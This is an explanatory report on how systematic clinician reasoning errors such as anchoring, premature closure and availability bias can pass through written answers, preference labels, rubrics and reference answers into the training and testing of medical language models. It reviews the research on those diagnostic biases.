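# Systematic clinician reasoning errors in expert feedback used to train medical language models

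## How clinicians' judgments become training and test data

A medical language model answers questions about health from patients or clinicians. Some are general chatbots, and others are models that developers have adapted to medicine. In both cases, the developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, then adjusts it until its answers resemble those of a competent clinician. Exam questions help only a little, because they have an answer key and most questions people ask about their health do not. Developers therefore recruit clinicians to write answers, compare answers and specify what a good answer should contain. This report uses "rater" for a clinician who does any of this work.

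Some of the mistakes raters make are systematic, and research on diagnosis has described several such tendencies. Anchoring means giving too much weight to early information and adjusting too little to what comes later. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis and no longer considering alternatives before weighing the evidence. Availability bias means judging a diagnosis more likely because it comes easily to mind, for instance after a recent similar case. If most raters share a tendency, hiring more of them does not remove it. How such an error could reach a model depends on how the developer collects the raters' judgments.

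One case will serve as an example throughout. A patient with known heart failure arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Heart failure can cause this, because a heart that pumps poorly lets fluid build up in the lungs. A pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung, can also cause it, and a patient may have both. A blood test and a CT scan can look for the clot, but testing takes time, exposes the patient to radiation and can produce false alarms. A missed clot can kill. A clinician's opinion on whether to test can reach a model as a written example answer, a preference label, a rubric that supplies rewards, or a reference answer in a test.

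### Written example answers

Here the rater reads a question and writes the reply that the model should have given. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to that reply, word by word. Suppose the clinician attributes the breathlessness to heart failure, recommends a diuretic to clear the fluid and doesn't mention a clot. The omission becomes part of the target, and nothing in the training data marks it as an omission.

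A small number of clinician-written answers can be enough to tune a medical language model. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) introduced Med-PaLM, an early medical model from Google. Its developers drew questions at random from three collections of consumer health questions and asked five clinicians in the United States and Britain to write exemplary answers. The clinicians then removed the questions that they thought made poor examples, generally because they felt unable to write an "ideal" answer, such as when the necessary information wasn't known. The developers used the remaining forty examples for instruction prompt tuning, which adjusts a short learned prefix and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

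With five writers and forty answers, one person's habits can account for much of the material. The filter keeps questions that clinicians feel they can answer well, which is sensible for teaching good form but may leave fewer uncertain cases that show a clinician considering two diagnoses. Later work has used larger sets, though not always much larger. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, cite findings that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a domain, and they infer that inconsistency among the experts who supply those examples has a disproportionate effect.

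### Preference labels

Comparing two answers takes less effort than writing one. The rater sees a question with two candidate answers and marks the better one. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025), a single training record consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a less-preferred response. It doesn't include the rater's reasons. If one answer to the breathless patient's question recommends a diuretic and the other adds a test for a clot, a rater might choose the shorter answer because it is clearer, because they considered a clot and judged it very unlikely, or because they never thought of a clot, and the record would be the same in each case.

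Developers use the records in two main ways, which *MedLLM* (2026) compares. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, which predicts how raters would score an answer, and then train the answering model to earn high predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the answering model directly on the preference pairs. Both methods train the answering model to produce whatever raters tended to prefer.

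A model can get closer to that target without becoming more medically accurate, even when the labels are sound. When the developers of MedLLM applied DPO to a very small model, of about 0.1 billion parameters, training sharply widened the gap between the probabilities it gave to correct and incorrect answers but changed its accuracy little. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), a study of models that handle medical images as well as text, suggests one reason why preference training can stall like this. Each label applies to a whole answer, and DPO spreads the resulting reward over every word, so the reward can attach to features other than the clinical content. The study found that models learned to reward style instead. Its remedy was to pair the model's own answer with a copy that changed only the clinically wrong phrases.

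According to the same study, expert comparisons are expensive, so developers of medical models commonly label an existing reference answer as the preferred one. If a clinician wrote that answer, it enters training again as the preferred response, even though no clinician compared it with another answer.

### Rubrics that supply rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points, for scoring an answer. The rater reads a case and writes down what a good answer must do and avoid. For the breathless patient, one criterion might award points for naming pulmonary embolism as a possible cause. A language model, called an LLM grader, then checks each new answer against every criterion, and the total score can serve as the reward in training.

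A clinician who writes a rubric for a case does not need to see the answers it will score. Their single reading of the case can affect the reward for thousands of model answers. If the clinician did not consider a blood clot, an answer that suggests testing for one earns no points for the suggestion, and it may lose points if the rubric also penalises unnecessary tests.

Writing rubrics takes a great deal of expert labour. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health conversations, required 262 physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese test, has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, or 75,000 in all. This workload gives developers a reason to have a model write the rubrics instead. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project that trains models to reason about hospital inpatients, the rubrics are written by a language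 model whose prompt begins by telling it that it is an expert clinician. It must include at least one criterion each for accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. It may also use what later happened to the patient, as long as the criteria never mention it. A clinician's judgment can still enter such a rubric through the model's training text, but by then it is hard to trace.

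### Reference answers in tests

The answer that a test treats as correct is called the reference standard. In the simplest design, a clinician reads a case and records a diagnosis or a recommended action, and a model scores a point if it gives the same one. If the recorded answer for the breathless patient is "worsening heart failure, no further tests", a model that advises testing for a clot is marked wrong. Developers do not train on that answer, but they compare versions of a model by their test scores, so the reference standard still influences which version they keep and what they try to fix next.

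Newer tests often replace the single answer with a rubric. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes two newer tests, HealthBench Professional and PhysicianBench. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases in which the model must write the next reply in a conversation with a clinician, and each case has its own physician-developed criteria. PhysicianBench sets 100 tasks in electronic health records and scores them at 670 checkpoints. Some checkpoints use a rubric, while a program verifies others by checking the state of the record after the model has finished. The program-verified checkpoints don't need a grader's opinion, but they still depend on someone's opinion of what the record should contain.

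A panel's ratings can also be the standard. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations with internet access and unlimited time, but without AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, released that May, above those from the physicians and the older models. It also found fewer failures of particular kinds, such as missed warning signs. These ratings are good evidence about what physicians prefer to read but weaker evidence about diagnosis, because a model would not be rated lower for missing a possibility that the panel also tended to overlook.

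### The scale of one developer's programme

OpenAI has published more figures about its use of clinicians than most developers have. It reported on 18 June 2026 that a network of more than 260 physicians across 60 countries, 49 languages and 26 specialties had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. The physicians assess whether a response is accurate, clear, complete, suitably cautious and useful, and they point out where it misses context, sounds too confident or should urge someone more firmly to see a doctor. Their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria.

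In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that the physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years. Spread evenly, that is about 2,300 reviews per physician, or three a day. A day later, another OpenAI announcement (2026) reported that the group had reviewed more than 600,000 outputs. The first figure counts reviews and the second counts outputs, but neither announcement makes clear whether each output had one reader or several. OpenAI could compare physicians' judgments only if several read the same output.

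It is also unclear how much of the feedback is used directly for training. The June account mentions only rubrics and evaluation criteria, but the second January announcement says the feedback "directly informed model training". OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) refers to "dedicated training" for health conversations. Executives told reporters in July that physicians help to train and evaluate the health features, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. None of these sources establishes whether a physician's rating becomes a preference label, a reward or a note to an engineer. There is good documentation that clinicians' judgments influence these models, but the path from a particular judgment to a particular behaviour has to be inferred.

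Some of the same people give feedback and build the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson told Becker's that many of the physicians behind ChatGPT Health had also taken part in HealthBench (*The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*). There are good practical reasons to reuse experienced raters, but if they share a habit of reasoning, it could enter both the training data and the test, in which case the test score would not show it.

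OpenAI's accounts don't let readers judge how likely that is, because they omit the instructions raters received, the time raters spent on each response, and any procedure for catching raters' errors. Such omissions are common. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major RLHF papers which found that most of the methods sections gave no statistics on agreement between raters. The ClinConsensus paper compares its test with HealthBench and lists HealthBench's mix of languages and its split between professional and lay conversations as "not reported."

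*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows that fuller disclosure is possible. It gives the role of each of its 14 clinicians, who came from seven Chinese hospitals. Two set the scope and principles, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three checked the supporting evidence, and two independent reviewers settled disputes. Every criterion that made a medical claim had to cite a traceable source. The physicians who wrote, reviewed or adjudicated criteria declared their conflicts of interest, and anyone with a direct conflict took no part in the final decision on the affected criterion.

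### Random error, systematic error and difference of opinion

Random error differs in direction from one judgment to the next. If an answer advising a clot test for the breathless patient deserves 8 points out of 10, and five raters give it 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, four of them are wrong, but their errors cancel out and the average is 8. If all five raters then see less need for the test because they read the words "known heart failure", and each takes off three points, the scores become 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the average falls to 5. This three-point drop is a systematic error, which is an error that pushes many judgments in the same direction.

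A short formula shows what more raters would do. If each rating carries a shared error *b* and an independent random error with variance *σ*², the expected squared error of the average of *n* ratings is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

In the invented example, *b* is −3 and *σ*² is 2. The expected squared error is 11 with one rater, 9.4 with five, and 9.004 with five hundred. Adding raters nearly eliminates the random part of the error but leaves the shared part at 9. The average of five hundred ratings is also very stable, which may seem like a reason to trust it.

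Raters can differ consistently without anyone being in error. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists score 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes calibrating together, and they did not know which model had written which response. On a five-point scale for how clearly a response stated its own limits, one psychiatrist averaged 3.8 and another 2.1. The stricter one gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Interviews showed that this psychiatrist gave high marks only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response was not presented as therapy and suggested professional help.

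The raters' disagreement was not random, and averaging their scores does not resolve it. Jafari and colleagues argue that the average represents no psychiatrist's actual view. Ratings from three people in one specialty cannot show how common this pattern is, but they are evidence that a consistent tendency in someone's ratings does not by itself prove a reasoning error. Both positions are defensible, and no laboratory test could decide between them.

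Two clinicians may both put the breathless patient's chance of a clot at 3 per cent but hold different opinions about scanning, because one worries more about radiation and false alarms and the other about a missed clot. A third clinician may make an error, estimating 3 per cent only because heart failure came first in the notes, when the patient's signs and history support 15 per cent. If most colleagues reason the same way, the error is systematic. All three clinicians might give the same chatbot answer the same score, so distinguishing between them requires other information, such as each rater's own estimate of the risk and a record of how often similar patients turn out to have a clot.

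## Anchoring and premature closure in diagnosis

The clinician made an anchoring error by underestimating the breathless patient's risk of a clot because heart failure came first in the notes. Hospital records and experiments give some evidence on whether many clinicians make such errors and whether they tend to err in the same direction, but researchers disagree about how much of what they observed was bad reasoning.

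### Three errors that can end in the same diagnosis

A clinician's estimate should change as findings come in, and Bayes' rule sets how far. In its simplest form,

odds after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the finding is in patients with the disease as in patients without it. Suppose the clinician initially puts the probability of a clot at 3 per cent, or odds of 3 to 97, and then learns that the patient has a racing heart and had an operation two weeks ago. If that combination is six times as common in patients with a clot, the odds become 18 to 97 and the probability rises to about 16 per cent.

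Given the same findings, an anchored clinician raises the estimate only to, say, 6 per cent, which is too close to the starting value. The starting value does not have to be relevant. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, point out that in the original psychological account a random number could pull an estimate towards it.

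In premature closure, the clinician stops gathering information too soon. A clinician who settles on heart failure without asking about recent operations may have correctly weighed everything they had heard. This differs from anchoring, in which the clinician gives too little weight to new findings.

A clinician with confirmation bias keeps working on the case but favours evidence for the diagnosis they already have in mind. For example, a clinician who suspects heart failure orders tests that could support that diagnosis and skips those that could point elsewhere. If one of the patient's legs is swollen, possibly from a clot, they read the swelling as another sign of retained fluid.

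Anchoring can lead to premature closure. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, found that clinicians who anchored took longer to reach the correct diagnosis and were more likely to close prematurely. They describe recovery from an anchor as adjustment, which premature closure cuts short and confirmation bias distorts.

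All three errors can leave the breathless patient with a diuretic and no test for a clot, so the final diagnosis often does not show which one occurred. Martínez and Martínez raise this problem with an experiment in which a patient's suggested diagnosis shifted physicians' decisions. The experimenters had not recorded what the physicians suspected beforehand, so the results do not show whether the suggestion acted as an anchor or gave physicians a hypothesis that they then set out to confirm. Martínez and Martínez recommend recording clinicians' first hypotheses and tracking the information they ask for next. They argue that the distinction matters for prevention, because a clinician who tests only for a favourite diagnosis needs different help from one who gives a first impression too much weight.

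### A phrase in the triage note

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) studied a situation similar to the running example of the breathless patient. It used US Department of Veterans Affairs records of 108,019 emergency visits between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Before a physician sees such a patient, a triage nurse records the reason for the visit. Although all the patients had heart failure, the nurse's entry mentioned it in only 4,392 visits (4.1 per cent).

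The researchers examined whether the mention changed how often physicians looked for a pulmonary embolism. They counted a visit as including a test if the physician ordered a D-dimer blood test, a chest CT scan with contrast, a ventilation/perfusion lung scan or a leg ultrasound. They excluded patients who had recently filled a prescription for a blood thinner, because a clot was either much less likely or already being treated. They compared visits to the same physician, so differences in caution between physicians could not produce the result. They also adjusted for age, the severity of the heart failure and four of the seven items in the Wells score, a common checklist for the risk of an embolism.

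Physicians tested for an embolism in 8.8 per cent of visits when the note mentioned heart failure and in 13.4 per cent when it did not, a difference of 4.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 5.7), or about a third less testing. Among patients who had a test, it came 15.5 minutes later on average when the note mentioned heart failure, at 90 minutes after arrival instead of 75. Physicians also ordered more BNP tests for these patients, which look for worsening heart failure (78.0 against 71.1 per cent), and diagnosed fewer embolisms during the visit (0.08 against 0.23 per cent). Within 30 days, however, the rates of diagnosed embolism were similar, at 1.2 per cent when the note mentioned heart failure and 1.1 per cent when it did not.

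The similar 30-day rates suggest that a mention of heart failure in the note did not signal a lower risk of a clot. If nurses had written "heart failure" when the patient seemed to be having a typical flare-up, a clot would have been less likely and less testing would have made sense. We would then also expect fewer of these patients to be diagnosed with a clot within 30 days, once other doctors had had time to find it. Diagnoses tended to come later when the note mentioned heart failure. Emergency physicians found 2 of the 43 embolisms diagnosed within 30 days in that group (about 5 per cent), compared with 231 of 1,081 (21 per cent) in the other patients. The study does not show which rate of testing was closer to ideal, but patients with the same risk should have had the same chance of a test.

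The comparison is imprecise because the smaller group had only 43 embolisms. The confidence interval for the 30-day difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, so the true rate could have been about a fifth lower when the note mentioned heart failure. Even that would not justify cutting testing by a third, if testing should be proportional to risk. Ly and colleagues also had to assume that a clot present at the visit would keep causing symptoms until someone found it. Some of the later diagnoses may have been new clots, for instance in patients who had been lying in a hospital bed, and a clot that no one looked for would not appear in the records.

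Nurses did not mention heart failure at random. Patients whose notes mentioned it had been admitted for heart failure more often in the previous year, and were less likely to have a racing heart (13.7 against 21.2 per cent) or low oxygen (7.1 against 12.7 per cent), two signs that might make a physician think of a clot. The researchers adjusted for these differences, and a smaller analysis of matched patients gave similar but less precise results. But the records lacked some of what a physician could see, such as whether the patient was coughing up blood, had signs of a clot in the leg or had swelling in both legs. They also did not include what the nurse knew about the patient.

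The physicians may also have been responding to the patient rather than the note, since someone who tells the nurse that their heart failure is getting worse will probably tell the physician too. Ly and colleagues could not rule this out. The physicians would still have been responding to an early suggestion, though, and the 30-day rates provide no evidence that it helped identify who had a clot.

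Because the records show only what physicians ordered, a physician who considered an embolism but gave it too low a probability would leave the same record as one who never considered it. The findings therefore fit premature closure as well as anchoring. Replying to critics in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), two of the researchers agreed that earlier anchoring studies had used numbers as anchors and that controlled experiments on anchoring to a diagnosis would be useful. They maintained that their study was among the first to support the idea in a clinical setting.

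If the adjustments were adequate, the gap in testing is a systematic error. The effect is modest, because physicians left most patients in both groups untested, and Ly and colleagues expect anchoring to account for a small share of delayed diagnoses. The patients were 72 years old on average and almost all men, and the study covers only one pair of diseases.

### A misleading detail placed early or late

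In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 written cases, each from a real patient with a confirmed diagnosis. The researchers prepared versions with a detail that suggested a different disease, placed at the beginning or the end, and a version without it. In one case, a man with cirrhosis mentioned that he had had surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier. A student who answered "recurrent prostate cancer" had followed the misleading detail.

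Every student diagnosed each case once, with four cases in each condition. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens so the researchers could measure how long students spent on each. Two experts scored each diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0), and recorded whether each incorrect diagnosis matched the misleading detail.

| Position of the misleading detail | Mean accuracy | Errors towards the misleading diagnosis | Seconds per word |
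|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| End | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The misleading detail lowered accuracy whether it came first or later, and more than doubled the errors in favour of the disease it suggested. Students were least accurate when the detail came first, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.17 was not statistically significant. The accuracy scores are therefore good evidence that the detail misled students, but poor evidence that it misled them more when they saw it early.

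The evidence for premature closure comes mainly from reading times. Students read about 11 per cent faster when the detail came at the beginning than when it was absent, which would save them about 11 seconds on a 200-word case. When the detail came at the end, their speed did not differ significantly from their speed without it. Al Essa and colleagues were testing premature closure against a rival explanation, in which the misleading diagnosis competes with the correct one. Competition should have slowed the students down, but an early detail sped them up. The researchers acknowledge that confirmation bias could also explain the faster reading, if students read the rest of the case mainly to check the diagnosis they already had.

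The participants were students who had not yet begun clinical training. They averaged only 0.27 even without a misleading detail, so many of them may not have known enough to resist one. Their instructions were to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and remember that "the first impression is often correct." All three conditions used these instructions, so they cannot alone explain the differences between conditions, but they may well have made those differences larger, as Al Essa and colleagues recognise.

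Some of the pattern also appears in people with more training. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes an earlier experiment that used the same three positions with residents (doctors in specialist training). They too were significantly less accurate when a case contained the misleading detail. In three online experiments with physicians, *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (2022) found that those who were more certain of their initial diagnosis asked for less information, evaluated new information in a more biased way and changed their diagnosis less often. Showing physicians a list of possible diagnoses early on made no significant difference. The findings about certainty are consistent with premature closure, although a physician may also have good reason to be certain.

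Researchers do not always find an anchoring effect. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (2025), a systematic review, includes a survey of 73 surgeons in which adding a detail meant to anchor them did not significantly change their decisions.

### The Bayesian objection

Geoff Norman of McMaster University doubts that results like those of Al Essa and colleagues reveal a bias. In *The stories the data can tell* (2026), a commentary on their experiment, he argues that students have no reason to treat the misleading detail differently from any other clinical fact, since only the experimenters know it is special. A rational diagnostician should change a probability in response to such a fact. A computer program that applied Bayes' rule to the cases, he argues, would also give the misleading diagnosis a higher probability when the detail was present. He reports that an AI model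 of a Bayesian diagnosis confirmed this for the cirrhosis case.

An ideal reasoner can reach the wrong diagnosis without miscalculating. Suppose that, without the extra detail, a case favours disease A over disease B by 4 to 1, and A is correct. If the detail is eight times as common in patients with B, the odds change to 4 to 8, and the reasoner chooses B. In the experiment, this reasoning was bound to look bad because the researchers had chosen cases in which the disease suggested by the detail was always absent. In ordinary practice, the suggested disease is sometimes present.

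The objection explains why accuracy fell when the detail was present and why so many of the errors favoured the disease it suggested. It predicts no difference between an early and a late detail, because multiplying the same likelihood ratios in a different order gives the same result. Norman accepts this and describes the effect of position as small. The difference in accuracy between early and late details was not significant, so there may be no effect of position on accuracy to explain.

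The reading times are harder to reconcile with the objection. Norman's imagined program uses all the data, whereas students who saw the detail early spent less time on the rest of the case. One could extend his argument by supposing that a rational reader who has to hurry will skim once one diagnosis looks very likely. Such skimming is premature if the early evidence did not justify that much confidence, but Al Essa and colleagues did not measure the students' confidence as they read. The evidence for a reasoning error in this experiment is therefore largely an 11 per cent difference in reading speed.

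The objection has less force against the study of veterans. All the patients in that study had heart failure, so mentioning it in the triage note would justify less testing only if patients with such notes were less likely to have a clot. The 30-day rates suggest that they were not. A physician might still have reasonably but mistakenly believed that the nurse's wording was informative.

A wrong diagnosis that most raters share is a problem for anyone averaging their judgments, whether or not Norman is right. But whether Norman is right does affect what could correct the label. Better reasoning might help a rater who settled on a diagnosis too early, while one who had already weighed the evidence properly would need more evidence, such as a scan result.

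### How often reviewers find these errors

Most estimates of how common these errors are come from diagnoses already known to be wrong. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) covers 100 such cases, collected from autopsies, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The reviewers used medical records and, where possible, interviews with the clinicians. They found cognitive factors in 74 per cent of the cases and problems with the system, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, in 65 per cent. Premature closure was the most common cause. The reviewers identified 548 factors in 93 cases, or almost six per case, so it was probably seldom the only cause.

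Physicians also name these errors when they look back at their own mistakes. Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, asked 130 physicians to describe their most memorable diagnostic error and choose from a list of ten biases. They chose about three biases per case on average; 60 per cent chose anchoring and 58.5 per cent chose premature closure. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 residents analysed their own cases. Twelve identified anchoring, and 11 said that gaps in their knowledge had contributed.

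Such figures depend heavily on memory and on the list that participants receive. In the Japanese survey, half the physicians had graduated at least 18 years earlier, while half the errors had occurred within four years of graduation, so many were recalling events from long ago. They filled in the questionnaire just before a workshop on diagnostic error. Watari and colleagues gave them an explanation of anchoring that included not considering other possibilities, which is very close to premature closure, so the two percentages may partly overlap.

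Knowing how a case ended can also affect how many biases a reviewer finds in it. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out the biases in each from a list. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They did not agree on which biases were present, and their agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

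These results make any count based on known failures less reliable, including the one by Graber and colleagues. Once a reviewer knows that the patient had a clot, stopping at a diagnosis of heart failure looks premature, even if the evidence at the time made a clot very unlikely. Hindsight could also explain some of the apparent harm. The surgical review cites a study of 736 general surgery cases that found an association between anchoring and fatal outcomes. If the people who classified those cases knew which patients had died, they may have looked harder for errors in those patients' care.

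In *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, Crowley, Legowski and colleagues (2012) avoided hindsight by using software to identify the biases. Seventy-one pathologists, from first-year residents to specialists in their second year of practice, examined digital slides of skin disease and recorded each finding and hypothesis as they went. The software flagged anchoring when a pathologist recorded a hypothesis, then new findings, then a final diagnosis that those findings did not support. It flagged stopping too early when a wrong or incomplete diagnosis repeated the hypothesis with no findings added in between.

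Among the wrong diagnoses, the software detected anchoring in 10.7 per cent, early stopping in 33.5 per cent and confirmation bias in 0.7 per cent. More training did not protect against early stopping, which was least common among the most junior residents. The figure for anchoring is far below the 60 per cent in the Japanese survey, but the two studies differ in their definitions, tasks and participants, so neither figure can be used to correct the other. Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016) had the same difficulty in their literature review, *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*. They rated 60 per cent of the studies as low quality and concluded that the true prevalence could not be estimated.

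Crowley and colleagues could also examine how often an early hypothesis turns out well, which reviews of failures leave out. When the pathologists began with a hypothesis and then added findings, their final diagnosis fitted those findings about as often as not. The same comparison was not possible for early stopping, because the software counted it only when the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

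## Availability bias, and whether missing knowledge explains the errors

Clinicians often draw their early hypotheses from memory. A physician who diagnosed a pulmonary embolism on Monday will probably think of one sooner when another breathless patient arrives on Tuesday. This becomes availability bias if the ease of recall makes the diagnosis seem more likely than the evidence warrants. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026) note in *Clarifying the muddle* that clinicians may also underestimate the likelihood of a disease they have not seen recently.

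### When a recent case is good evidence

A recent case should change a clinician's starting odds only as far as it shows how common the disease now is among similar patients. A clinician who has seen flu all week is right to expect more of it. Suppose flu normally accounts for 5 per cent of a clinic's coughing patients, but 30 per cent during an epidemic. If fever is twice as common with flu as without it, a coughing patient with a fever has about a 10 per cent chance of having flu in an ordinary week and a 46 per cent chance during the epidemic.

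Amoretti and Lalumera give outbreaks and seasonal flu as examples of cases where availability leads to reliable judgments. They add that such shortcuts work only where disease patterns are stable, the information is accurate and unusual cases are rare. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some clinicians mistook the new disease for flu because flu was familiar.

Pulmonary embolism is not contagious, so Monday's diagnosis gives almost no information about Tuesday's patient. If the patient's risk would have been 3 per cent without Monday's case, it is still 3 per cent.

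### Experiments with an earlier case and a Wikipedia entry

Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 18 first-year and 18 second-year internal medicine residents in Rotterdam. The residents first evaluated the diagnoses given for six written cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases intuitively. Four of these resembled earlier cases but had different correct diagnoses. Finally, they diagnosed those four again using structured reflection, which involves listing the findings, identifying any that do not fit the first diagnosis, and checking alternatives against the same findings.

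| Mean score out of 4 | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Cases unlike the earlier ones, intuitive reasoning | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Cases resembling earlier ones, intuitive reasoning | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| The same resembling cases, after reflection | 2.31 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse on the cases that resembled earlier ones. They also gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often when they had seen a similar case (1.44 times per resident, against 0.72). The first-year residents did better on the similar cases. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues point out that physicians tend to rely more on intuition as they gain experience, which could explain the difference. But each group had only 18 people, and both differences were barely statistically significant.

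Reflection raised the second-year residents' score by 0.48 points and the first-year residents' score by 0.28. Since the first-year residents had shown no availability bias, reflection must have done more than remove it. No comparison group reviewed the cases a second time without reflecting, so some of the gain may have come simply from seeing the cases again.

*Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of reading about a disease instead of seeing an earlier case. Thirty-eight internal medicine residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they diagnosed eight cases. Two resembled the disease they had read about, two resembled the other disease, and four were fillers.

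Mean accuracy was 0.56 on the cases resembling the disease in the entry and 0.70 on those resembling the other disease. Residents mistook a case for the disease it resembled about twice as often if they had read about that disease (a mean of 0.61, against 0.29). Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain this, because the cases that resembled the disease some residents had read about were the comparison cases for other residents. Structured reflection raised accuracy on the cases resembling the disease in the entry to 0.71. The residents did not reflect on the comparison cases, so the experiment does not show whether reflection would have improved accuracy on those too.

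### Embolism testing after a recent diagnosis

Ly (2021) looked for availability bias in practice in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*. The data covered 416,720 visits for shortness of breath to 7,370 emergency physicians and came from the same Veterans Affairs records system as the later study of triage notes. Ly compared each physician's testing before and after they had diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, adjusting for risk factors such as recent surgery and a fast pulse.

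Physicians tested 9.0 per cent of patients on average. In the ten days after diagnosing an embolism, their testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), a relative increase of about 15 per cent. Ly found no significant increase in any later ten-day period, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

Several checks make other explanations less likely. The recorded characteristics of the physicians' patients did not change significantly after the diagnosis. Physicians did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays, so they were not testing more in general. They also did not test more for embolism after diagnosing a collapsed lung, another cause of breathlessness. Fear of lawsuits probably mattered less than it would elsewhere, because patients cannot sue Veterans Affairs physicians for malpractice in civil court.

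The extra tests were not necessarily mistakes, because physicians may have been testing too little before a recent embolism reminded them to look for clots. Ly could not settle this by comparing how often tests found a clot before and after the diagnosis. The period before it contained, by definition, no visit with a diagnosed embolism, so tests would seem to find more clots afterwards even if physicians had not become better at choosing whom to test. Still, two patients with the same risk had different chances of being tested depending on whether their physician had diagnosed an embolism the week before.

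Averaging partly cancels availability errors when raters have had different recent experiences, such as one having just treated a clot and another pneumonia. The errors become systematic when raters share the experience, for instance because they have all followed the same news about a disease. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that shared reading could be enough to cause such errors, though it did not involve rating a model's answers.

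### Experiments that did not find the bias

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, used the 2010 procedure with new cases and 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States. Residents who had seen a similar case were not significantly more likely to give that case's diagnosis. Mamede and Schmidt were on the team, so inexperience with the method is unlikely to explain the failure to reproduce the bias. The team suggests that the new cases prompted more careful thought because they had so many possible diagnoses.

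In *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2020) wrote cases in which the evidence was evenly split between two diagnoses, such as pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. Participants had earlier confirmed one of the two diagnoses in another patient. Availability bias would have led them to favour that diagnosis, but neither residents nor experienced emergency physicians did. Medical students named one of the two plausible diagnoses more often after a related case (84 to 94 per cent of the time) than without one (73 per cent), perhaps because the earlier case reminded them of the whole group of related diseases.

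Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that their balanced cases may have suppressed the effect they were looking for. Together, the experiments show that a recent case can mislead physicians, but not that it reliably does. The mixed results also raise the question of why some physicians are not misled.

### Faulty reasoning or missing knowledge

One side of the dispute blames the way physicians reason. Scott (2009), in *Errors in clinical reasoning*, attributes most such errors to the frailty of human thinking under complexity, uncertainty and time pressure, not to inadequate knowledge. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, takes the same view in a lecture for first-year emergency medicine residents, and traces the biases to fast, intuitive "System 1" thinking rather than slow, analytical "System 2" thinking. Debiasing therefore teaches physicians to recognise common biases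 and risky situations, and to use strategies that counter them. Graber and colleagues' review of 100 diagnostic errors seems to support this view, since the reviewers attributed only about 3 per cent to gaps in knowledge. However, the reviewers knew that the diagnoses were wrong, and a reviewer cannot easily tell whether a physician ignored a possibility or didn't know enough to think of it.

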